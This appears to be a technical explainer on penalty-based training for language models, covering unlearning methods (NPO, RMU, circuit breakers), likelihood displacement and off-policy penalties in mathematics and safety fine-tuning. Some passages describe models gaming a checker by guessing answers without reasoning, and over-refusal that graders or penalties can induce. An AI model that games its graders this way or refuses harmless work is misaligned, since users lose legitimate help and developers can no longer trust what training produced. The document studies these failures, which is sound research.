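*Gradient ascent* minimises log π(y), which has no lower limit. It lowers the bad output's logit by 1 − p, so the push approaches full strength as the output's probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained this way soon lost their general abilities and wrote gibberish. Trainers can stop early, but the right time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern. Gradient ascent is useful as a simple baseline, and possibly for a few small steps alongside ordinary training on good text.

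Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to keep the strong initial push and weaken it later. They start from DPO and delete the preferred answer. With ρ now standing for π(y)/π_ref(y), the bad output's probability relative to the reference model, this leaves

L = (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β)

The weight on the log-likelihood gradient is the derivative of L with respect to log π(y). Since ρ^β = exp(β log ρ), its derivative is βρ^β, and the chain rule gives

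(2/β) · βρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) = 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β)

Training minimises L, so it pushes the output down with this weight. The weight is 1 at the start, when π = π_ref, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight approaches zero as π falls, but a smaller β keeps it close to 1 for longer, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

The table shows how far one step lowers the logit of an output that had a probability of 1% under the reference model.

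| Current probability | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |

Unlikelihood training pushes only weakly on a rare output, even at the first step. NPO starts at full strength even if the output's initial probability is one in 100,000, and weakens only after making the output much rarer than it was. NPO therefore suits rare harmful outputs that a developer can supply as text.

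The fading weight can greatly slow training. Suppose a full-strength step lowers the output's log-probability by 0.1. Gradient ascent then takes 46 steps to make the output 100 times rarer and 92 to make it 10,000 times rarer. NPO takes about 500 and 50,000 steps with β = 1, and about 50 and 120 with β = 0.1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier. The distance its parameters move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

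Answer length also matters, because ρ compares the probabilities of whole answers. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes a fifth less likely, the weight falls to 0.19 even with β = 0.1. For long harmful answers, a β that looks small may therefore end the push early.

None of these losses specifies what the model should write instead. Trainers usually add a *retain* loss, which is ordinary training on harmless text. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Safe Unlearning, which combines an NPO-style penalty on harmful answers with supervised training on refusals and on helpful answers to harmless questions. A developer who can write refusals has little reason to leave them out of training.

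### Changing how the model represents harmful text

Two other methods need harmful text but have no term for its likelihood. They change the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) moves the hidden states of harmful text towards a meaningless target. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss as

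‖h(x_harmful) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_harmless) − h₀(x_harmless)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. The trainer picks the direction u at random before training, c sets the length of the target c·u, and α sets the strength of the second term, which protects harmless text. The gradient of the first term with respect to h is 2(h − c·u). If the hidden state could move freely, each step with a step size of 0.1 would close a fifth of the remaining distance to the target. The push therefore weakens as h approaches the target and reaches zero there, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

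RMU is hard to tune. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports a search over its settings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most combinations either had no effect or seriously damaged the model, and the best value of α was 1,000. Some variants choose c automatically. The one in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) makes the target longer when the original hidden state is longer. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs the hidden state without regard to which features carry the harmful knowledge. The same features may carry harmless knowledge too.

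*Circuit breakers* have no fixed target. They turn the hidden states of harmful text away from their original direction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give the loss on harmful text as

ReLU(cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the new hidden state and the original one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second term again keeps the hidden states of harmless text close to the original. The gradient of cos θ has size sin θ/‖h‖, so the push grows as the two directions separate, and the ReLU switches it off once they are at right angles. For an exact copy of the original model, θ is zero and so is the gradient. Some small random difference, such as noise added during training, has to start the process.

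Neither method multiplies the gradient of a log-likelihood by a negative number, so neither contains a negative gradient in the strict sense. They still belong with the penalties because their main term can only be computed on harmful text, and because later layers cannot easily predict the next harmful word from a scrambled state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues class both as unlearning methods because they make harmful answers much less likely.

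They measured this with *perplexity*, which is one divided by the typical probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 2 means a probability of about 50% per token. They trained two models on 100 harmful questions, mixed with 1,000 harmless conversations, and measured the perplexity of harmful answers to those questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 1.80 | 1.96 |
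| Supervised training on refusals | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| DPO, larger β | 2.71 | 83 |
| DPO, smaller β | 1.4 million | 20 million |
| RMU | 31,500 | 9,950 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.95 million | 21,300 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7 million | 860,000 |

The methods that act on hidden states pushed harmful text down about as effectively as some that penalise its likelihood. DPO's effect depended heavily on β, as expected from its gradient. Supervised training on refusals, the one safety method in the table that trains only on good outputs, hardly changed the perplexity of harmful answers.

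However, perplexity understates the effect of the refusals because it averages over all the tokens. For a 200-token answer, a rise from 1.80 to 1.82 means the whole answer has become about nine times less likely. All of that drop could come from the first word, where the model either refuses or starts to comply. If so, once the model had started the harmful answer, it would be as likely as before to write the rest.

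## Checking where the removed probability goes

A perplexity in the millions shows that a model will almost never write a particular harmful text, but not what it will write instead. If the trainer doesn't supply a good answer, where the removed probability goes depends on the model's existing probabilities and on the parameters its answers share. It may go to refusals, nonsense or a different harmful answer.

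### Why the favourite answer gains most

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) described a *squeezing effect*, in which penalties concentrate probability on the answer that was already most likely. This happens because a penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of the most likely answer rises most.

Suppose a model has five possible answers to a request for a phishing email, and the trainer penalises the email once with a step size of 1. The table shows the result when the email is rare and when it is common.

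| Answer | Rare email: before | After | Common email: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 69.6% | 30% | 43.7% |
| Change of subject | 25% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| Safety advice | 10% | 7.0% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Clarifying question | 4% | 2.7% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Phishing email | 1% | 0.24% | 50.5% | 33.2% |

When the email is common, all four harmless answers gain. When it is rare, only the refusal does. The refusal gains 9.6 percentage points although the email loses only 0.76, and the rest comes from three harmless answers that nobody penalised. For a small step, an unpenalised answer i gains only if

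π(i) > Σπ² − π(H)

where H is the penalised output. The right-hand side is 0.42 in the rare case, which only the refusal exceeds, and negative in the common case.

Here the most likely answer is a refusal, so the squeeze does little harm. But the arithmetic is the same whatever the answers contain. Suppose a jailbreak has made a second phishing email the most likely answer, at 60%, and left the refusal at 25%. Penalising the rare email then makes the second email more likely and lowers the probability of a refusal to 20.4%.

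The effect should disappear when the trainer rewards one answer and penalises another equally, because the terms that move the other logits cancel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains why it returns in longer answers. Suppose the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". At the first word that differs, the preceding text is the same, so those terms cancel. After that, the penalty applies to text that follows "I don't", where no reward offsets it.

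Ren tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. Prolonged DPO made the preferred answers, the rejected answers and random strings of words all less likely. The probability of the random strings fell much faster than under supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The lost probability went to the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position. This sequence is often not a sensible answer, and Ren links its rise to models that repeat a phrase over and over. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that several effects seen in simple softmax models appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

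Since the squeeze is strongest on unlikely outputs, Ren proposes making the rejected answers more likely first, by fine-tuning the model on both answers in each pair before running DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as judge, this model's answers were preferred 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four rounds. With Claude as judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. This is a poor remedy for harmful text, because it begins by teaching the model to write that text. Ren acknowledges the risk and suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

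### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

The explanation of the squeezing effect assumes that logits move independently. In a real model, related words share parameters, so the removed probability can go to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that likelihood displacement, the fall in a preferred answer's probability, can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

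| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the removed probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

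This happens because of how a model computes its logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the last hidden state and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

Suppose the first number in each word's vector measures agreement and the second measures how common the word is. "Yes" is (2, 2), "No" is (−2, 2) and "Never", a more emphatic refusal, is (−3, 0). The hidden state starts at (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2), which points partly towards agreement.

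| Distance moved along (1, 2) | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 3% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 0.002% | 88% |

"No" keeps gaining on "Never", so the DPO loss falls throughout, even as the model changes its answer to "Yes".

### When safety training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to make two models refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two answers to each from the model itself. An automatic judge marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and the researchers used a general-purpose reward model to pick the preferred one.

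After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. The researchers had trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall.

In most pairs the rejected answer was itself a refusal, so the training mostly penalised refusals, and the result is not evidence that penalising harmful answers backfires. It does show that sampling both answers from the model, which should reduce squeezing, doesn't prevent displacement if the answers are too similar.

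The remedy was to discard such pairs. To find them, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each answer, giving totals s⁺ for the preferred answer and s⁻ for the rejected one, and compute

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖²

A high score means the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. In tests on ordinary preference data, split into groups of 512 pairs, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with the lowest scores. The number of characters that differed between the answers didn't predict the losses.

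For the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which prevented the fall in refusals. Using DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The filter mostly kept pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. A developer could select such pairs with a judge alone, but a model that already refuses most requests produces few of them.

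*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing more specifically to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. DPO has a built-in factor that should weaken the push against these answers, but the paper argues that it often doesn't shrink enough. Wang and colleagues warn against using a one-step calculation to explain a whole training run. When they trained only on bad examples with NPO, the penalty kept moving the model towards the answers it finally gave. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties partly offset the rewards and showed no stable direction of their own.

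Displacement can also occur in on-policy training. On 40 mathematics questions, Ren compared one GRPO update with a version that ignored wrong answers. On most questions, correct answers gained more probability when wrong answers were not penalised. Wrong solutions often contain correct steps, and GRPO penalises those too. With GRPO, one model averaged 41.1 on five mathematics benchmarks. Weakening the penalty on the tokens most like those in correct answers raised the average to 41.9, while removing every penalty lowered it to 39.8.

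### Penalties that never switch off

On-policy penalties are self-limiting, because a model that rarely writes a bad answer is rarely penalised for it. Off-policy training removes this limit, because it can keep penalising a logged answer that the model itself would rarely write. Suppose a log contains one phishing email and the model can only write it or refuse. Each unit-step penalty divides the email's odds by about seven, however low they already are, so ten penalties make the odds roughly 500 million times smaller.

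*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that REINFORCE on logged data shares this problem with gradient ascent, since its loss has no lower bound either. Training keeps pushing bad answers down, and in a network this also changes parameters that good answers depend on. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, then trained the model on them without a KL penalty. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase that introduces a final answer.

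Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, worked out when repeated penalties can settle. Let ρ be the total weight of the penalties divided by the total weight of the rewards. If m₊ is the average of the good examples and m₋ the average of the bad ones, training heads for

m₊ + ρ/(1 − ρ) · (m₊ − m₋)

This formula applies to the earlier example of the ball-throwing robot. If the good throw is 5 m/s and the bad one is 4 m/s, the target speed is 5.4 m/s for ρ = 0.3 and 14 m/s for ρ = 0.9. No stable target exists when ρ is 1 or more.

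For a language model, the averages are probabilities. If the phishing email never appears among the good examples and is the only bad example, even ρ = 0.1 gives it a target of −11%. No policy can assign a negative probability, so the email's logit keeps falling. Keeping the penalties small relative to the rewards therefore slows this fall but doesn't stop it.

Huo and colleagues also tested which penalties cause collapse, using a simulated task with a Gaussian policy. Removing or capping the penalties on actions the policy had already moved far away from eliminated the collapses, while removing the penalties on actions it still often took barely reduced them. Moderate penalties also raised the reward above what positive-only training achieved. This supports weakening penalties as the policy moves away from the penalised actions, rather than dropping all penalties. However, a Gaussian policy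 exaggerates the danger because a penalty's push grows with the policy's distance from the action, whereas in a softmax the push on the logits stays constant.

### Ways to limit the push

*TOPR*, the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, leaves good examples at full weight and multiplies each penalty by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

μ is the older policy that produced the data. If an answer's probability was 1% under μ and is now 0.01%, its penalty shrinks to a hundredth. On the mathematics problems, TOPR kept improving where REINFORCE collapsed, and it clearly beat training on the correct solutions alone. In a harsher test, 60% of the solutions were wrong and the researchers relaxed the usual limit on the size of each update. TOPR still improved the model. Standard importance sampling, which multiplies the weight of every example, good or bad, by π(y)/μ(y) without a cap, made the model worse.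 The share of its solutions that were "bad reasonings" rose from 12% to 31% over training.

TOPR weakens its penalty on an output as that output becomes rarer, and for long answers the penalty almost disappears very early. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes a fifth less likely, the penalty falls to about two ten-billionths of its original strength.

*AsymRE* (asymmetric REINFORCE), which Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025, lowers the baseline by a constant δ. The earlier group of six harmless and two harmful answers had an average reward of 0.75, so without GRPO's division the usual weights are +0.25 for the harmless answers and −0.75 for the harmful ones. With δ = 0.25 the weights become +0.5 and −0.5, and with δ = 0.75 the harmful answers are no longer penalised.

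Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that this change is the same as adding imitation of the data. Subtracting a lower baseline adds δ to every weight, so

AsymRE update = ordinary update + δ × (supervised update on every answer in the data)

Like the imitation term in PMPO, the added imitation keeps the policy near graded answers. But it also applies to the harmful answers, and in the example it cancels a third of their penalty. For a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty, Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a shift that shrinks as the data grows is enough for the trained policy to do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Without the shift, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. Le Roux and colleagues point out that lowering the baseline generally guarantees stability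 only once the baseline reaches the lowest reward, which makes the method positive-only.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO is asymmetric too. It stops training from pushing down a bad token that has already become less likely, but not one that has become more likely. Clipping also slows learning from old data. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, PPO with a 20% limit improved little because most examples soon fell outside the permitted range.

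Huo and colleagues' own method, *DRPO*, bases the penalty on the output's current probability, π, and doesn't need its probability under the old model. The penalty stays at full strength until π falls below a threshold π₀, and is then multiplied by (π/π₀)^k, where the trainer chooses π₀ and k. The next table compares the penalties on an output that had a probability of 1% under the old model. Rewards are 1 and −1, and the average reward is zero.

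| Method | Now 1% | Now 0.1% | Now 0.01% | Now 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AsymRE, δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PPO clipping at 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| DRPO, π₀ = 0.1%, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

DRPO's fixed threshold is a drawback for rare harms. With these settings, an output with an initial probability of one in a million gets only 3% of the full penalty at the first step, whereas TOPR would start at full strength.

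Huo and colleagues compared these methods on number puzzles by repeatedly training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same fixed set of right and wrong answers.

| Method | Solved with the most likely answer | Solved in at least one of eight samples | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | 7.6% | 15.7% | 99.4% |
| TOPR (a variant) | 7.5% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| AsymRE | 6.8% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
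| DPO | 2.3% | 8.5% | 66.2% |

DRPO, TOPR and AsymRE all kept the model's output valid, with only small differences between them. In a separate comparison with two runs per method, positive-only training solved 14.0% of puzzles in eight samples and DRPO solved 15.7%. On this task, avoiding collapse mattered much more than which stable method was used. Neither Huo et al. nor Le Roux et al. measured a rare harmful answer, for which a fading penalty is a bigger drawback.

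### What to watch during training

The loss keeps falling during both displacement and collapse, so trainers should instead track the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, including on prompts outside the training set. If both log-probabilities are falling, probability is moving to other answers. This can be harmless, as when it moves from "Yes" to another spelling of "yes", so trainers also have to sample answers and grade the new ones.

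Squeezing shows up directly as a drop in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. In the five-answer example with the rare email, one penalty lowers entropy from 1.06 to 0.87. Entropy also falls when a model settles on a good refusal, so a drop doesn't prove damage, but it is a reason to read samples. Ren's more specific test checks whether the sequence of most likely tokens gains probability while every other answer loses it.

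Garbled text is easy to count if answers have a required format. In the puzzle experiment, a third of DPO's expressions were invalid. For open-ended answers, trainers can look for repeated phrases and measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text. They should run these checks throughout training, because REINFORCE appeared to be working normally before it collapsed.

A model can pass all these checks on harmful prompts and still have started refusing harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses this with the same equations as Ren and Sutherland. Because similar prompts share parameters, training a model not to write phishing emails can make it refuse to explain how to recognise them. Harmless questions on the same subject as the penalised requests are the best test for this. The probability of the first token is an early indicator, because refusals often begin there.

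## Comparing rewards and penalties in language models

The most direct way to compare rewards and penalties is to train the same model on the same problems with one of them switched off. Most such experiments use mathematics, because a program can check the answers.

### When imitating good answers is enough

Tajwar and colleagues began with artificial problems whose best answers were known. In the simplest, a small model wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. In one version the starting model rarely chose the best tokens, and in the other it already favoured them. The researchers trained the model on a fixed dataset using two positive-only methods, best-of-n and reward-weighted regression, as well as IPO, a method related to DPO that penalises rejected answers. They also tested best-of-n with an added penalty on rejected answers.

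Adding the penalty improved best-of-n in both versions and closed most of the gap to IPO. IPO's advantage over the best positive-only method was smaller when the starting model already favoured the best tokens. With such a starting model, best-of-n beat IPO in an even simpler problem with one-token answers.

The same pattern appeared when language models learned to write answers of a particular length. When the shortest answers were best, DPO clearly beat supervised training on the preferred answers. When the best answers were close to the average length, all the methods did about equally well. These results are the evidence for the paper's claim that imitation can be enough when good answers are already likely. On two sets of ordinary preference data, DPO improved the models more than supervised training did.

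Training only on the better outputs helps less when the model rarely produces good ones. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. The trainer samples two answers and keeps one, choosing a refusal if there is one. A model that imitates the kept answers perfectly will refuse 99% of the time. But if the model refuses only 1% of the time at first, the same procedure raises its refusal rate to only about 2%. DPO can go further with the same pairs, because it keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities however often each appears in the data. A safety-trained model usually refuses ordinary harmful requests, as in the first case, but rarely refuses when a jailbreak works on it, as in the second.

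Repeating the procedure with fresh samples from the newly trained model also gives positive-only training some of the benefit of a penalty. Each round squares the share of harmful answers, so a model that starts with 1% refusals reaches 72% after seven rounds and 99.997% after ten. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples and penalties each improved results, and that DPO on fresh samples did best when good answers were initially unlikely. They also prove that weighted likelihood on fresh samples minimises a version of KL(policy‖target), the divergence behind Neumann's cost-averse robots. On a fixed dataset, it minimises KL(target‖policy) instead.

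### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested rewards and penalties separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems. In one run they only rewarded correct answers, and in another they only penalised wrong ones. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
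|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties plus weak rewards | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched PPO and GRPO on the first try, although the model never trained on a correct answer, and it preserved the model's ability to find a solution in 256 tries. Training with rewards alone also improved first-try accuracy, but on MATH the model did worse than before training when given four tries. The MATH figures are more reliable than those for AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so its ten-point gap at 256 tries is a difference of three problems.

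A second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which the researchers turned off for training. Penalties alone raised its first-try score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with thinking on. Rewards alone brought no improvement and made it significantly worse on two of the three tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewards strengthen whatever the model currently does most, while penalties let other abilities emerge.

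Rewards-only training gives right and wrong answers weights of 1 and 0, and penalties-only training gives them 0 and −1. These weights differ by a constant, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average on-policy update. It is therefore odd that the two methods produce different results, and the difference must come from what happens in individual samples.

Suppose a model produces two correct solutions to a problem, A and B, with a probability of 45% each, and a wrong one, C, with a probability of 10%. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1.

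| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Reward a sampled A | 67.4% | 24.8% | 7.8% |
| Penalise a sampled C | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.8% |

Rewards are smaller in effect on C but nine times as frequent, so for small steps the two kinds of training reduce C equally on average. However, rewarding A also takes probability from B. The model is then more likely to sample A again, and an accident of sampling can grow until B has almost disappeared. This is the same self-reinforcement that Chung and colleagues found in their two-action problem. Penalising C leaves A and B equal. (If A had been more likely than B, the squeezing effect would have favoured A.)

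Real training departs from the identity in other ways. Zhu and colleagues clipped large changes and made four updates from each batch, so the later updates used slightly outdated samples.

The penalties-only model got worse when training continued for hundreds of steps. Adding back the rewards at a tenth of their normal strength prevented this and gave the results in the last row of the first table.

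### Where one signal alone fails

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with a different set of problems. They compared training on each signal alone with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both.

| Starting model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
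| Qwen3-8B-Base | Dropped sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | Fluctuated, and eventually produced garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

Only Qwen2.5-Math, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, benefited from training with rewards alone or penalties alone. Penalties alone matched DAPO over 32 tries but did not beat it. Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer was likely to raise the probability of a sensible alternative. When penalties lowered the probability of Qwen3-8B-Base's most probable tokens, some of that probability went to irrelevant ones, and repeated penalties led the model to produce nonsense.

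The checker graded only the final answer, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a careful solution, and rewards-only training made the answers shorter and shorter. A safety grader that rewards any harmless response could similarly encourage the model to refuse every request that looks risky.

Tang and colleagues also made 16 updates per batch, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues, so more of Tang's training used outdated samples. Tang and colleagues found another source of instability in the software. The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and training on wrong answers widened that difference.

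Combining rewards and penalties worked better on all three models, as it did when Gemma was fine-tuned with PMPO. On Qwen2.5-Math, the best balance gave penalties twice the weight of rewards. Zhu and colleagues' method, which cuts rewards to a tenth of their strength, averaged 0.8 to 1.2 points more than DAPO across five reasoning tests. Those gains are close to the margin of error, but they show that a small reward can be enough to avoid the failures of penalties alone.

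Positive-only training looks much better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which tested RAFT, a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning, with four answers per problem. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for outdated samples. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Negative weights? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
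| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat plain REINFORCE. These figures measure accuracy on a single try. Zhu and colleagues also found that rewards alone did well on that measure, so the two studies agree more than they seem to. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but then its answers lost their variety, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it.

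Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beat REINFORCE. On the Llama model, the largest gain came from discarding problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO already ignores such groups, but REINFORCE penalises every answer in them, even though there is no correct answer to reinforce. The equivalent in safety training is a jailbreak that works every time. GRPO provides no training signal in this case, while REINFORCE pushes the model away from its answers without showing it a refusal. The trainer can solve both problems by supplying a refusal.

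### How much of each signal

Decugis and colleagues explain many of these differences by separately adding up the weight on successes and the weight on failures. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 25,000 programming problems and varied the balance between the two totals.

The models' outputs became less varied when rewards dominated training, because correct solutions resemble one another and training concentrated probability on a few of them. When penalties dominated, outputs stayed varied and the models learned quickly at first, but their performance later declined and they solved fewer problems within 100 tries. Penalties can therefore look better in short training runs than in long ones.

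The researchers traced the decline to the model's output layer by comparing it with the same layer before training and breaking the change into independent directions. With penalty-heavy training, a single direction accounted for 78–96% of the change in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61–62% for balanced methods. Failures differ widely, so when training adds up the penalties, the features particular to each failure cancel out and leave a push against what they share, in this case tokens that aren't code. If penalties on varied harmful answers combine in the same way, the shared direction could be a push against the whole subject, which would make the model refuse harmless questions about it.

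The paper's method, FADE, starts with equal total rewards and penalties, then strengthens the penalties once the variety of the model's outputs has fallen to a target level. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best first-try score 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed weighting, and the larger model reached its best score 2,000 steps sooner.

The total reward and penalty weights depend on how often the model fails, as well as on the weights the trainer chooses. In Zhu and colleagues' recipe, a model with a success rate of p has a total reward weight of 0.1p and a total penalty weight of 1 − p.

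| Success rate | Total reward weight | Total penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.063 | 0.37 |
| 91% | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The recipe makes each penalty ten times as strong as each reward. Penalties outweigh rewards overall when it is used on mathematics, but rewards outweigh penalties when it is used on a harm that occurs 1% of the time, so a balance that works on mathematics can't simply be copied to safety training.

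### Labelling text as good or bad

Before RECAP labelled robot actions in 2025, researchers had trained language models on text labelled in a similar way. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced Quark, which samples text from a model, sorts it into groups by reward and puts a marker for the group at the start of each text. The model learns to imitate the text in every group, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. Users then prompt the model with the marker for the highest-reward group. Lu and colleagues used Quark to reduce toxic and repetitive text.

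In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model. They used scores to label passages as good or bad, and compared this with four other ways of using the same scores, including removing bad text, weighting text by reward and penalising bad text with unlikelihood training. Labelling gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model capable. It cut unwanted text up to tenfold, both in ordinary use and with prompts chosen to provoke it. It worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

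The models in that study were small, and developers cannot label the pretraining data of a model they have already trained. Still, labels worked better than both a penalty and plain filtering in the study's comparison.

### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should rely mainly on telling models what is wrong. The argument runs as follows:

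1. What makes one answer better than another depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect each other, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it.
2. Models trained on comparisons therefore learn rough substitutes for quality, such as agreeing with the user.
3. Prohibitions are separate, checkable and stable. An answer either contains malware or it doesn't.
4. Each new prohibition removes some answers and never brings any back. With enough of them, nearly every remaining answer is acceptable.

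Cheng offers no new experiments and cites the results of Zhu and colleagues as evidence. Penalties alone failed on two of the three models that Tang and colleagues tested, which weakens that evidence.

The fourth step is true of a list of permitted answers, but training changes probabilities, so penalising one phishing email can make another more likely, even if both are prohibited. A model can also satisfy every prohibition by refusing everything. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive feedback, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency.

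Even in safety, prohibitions depend on context more than the third step allows. For example, a company's security team may want a sample phishing email to train its staff. Whether that request is acceptable depends on who is asking and why, and Cheng says such dependence makes preferences hard to specify.

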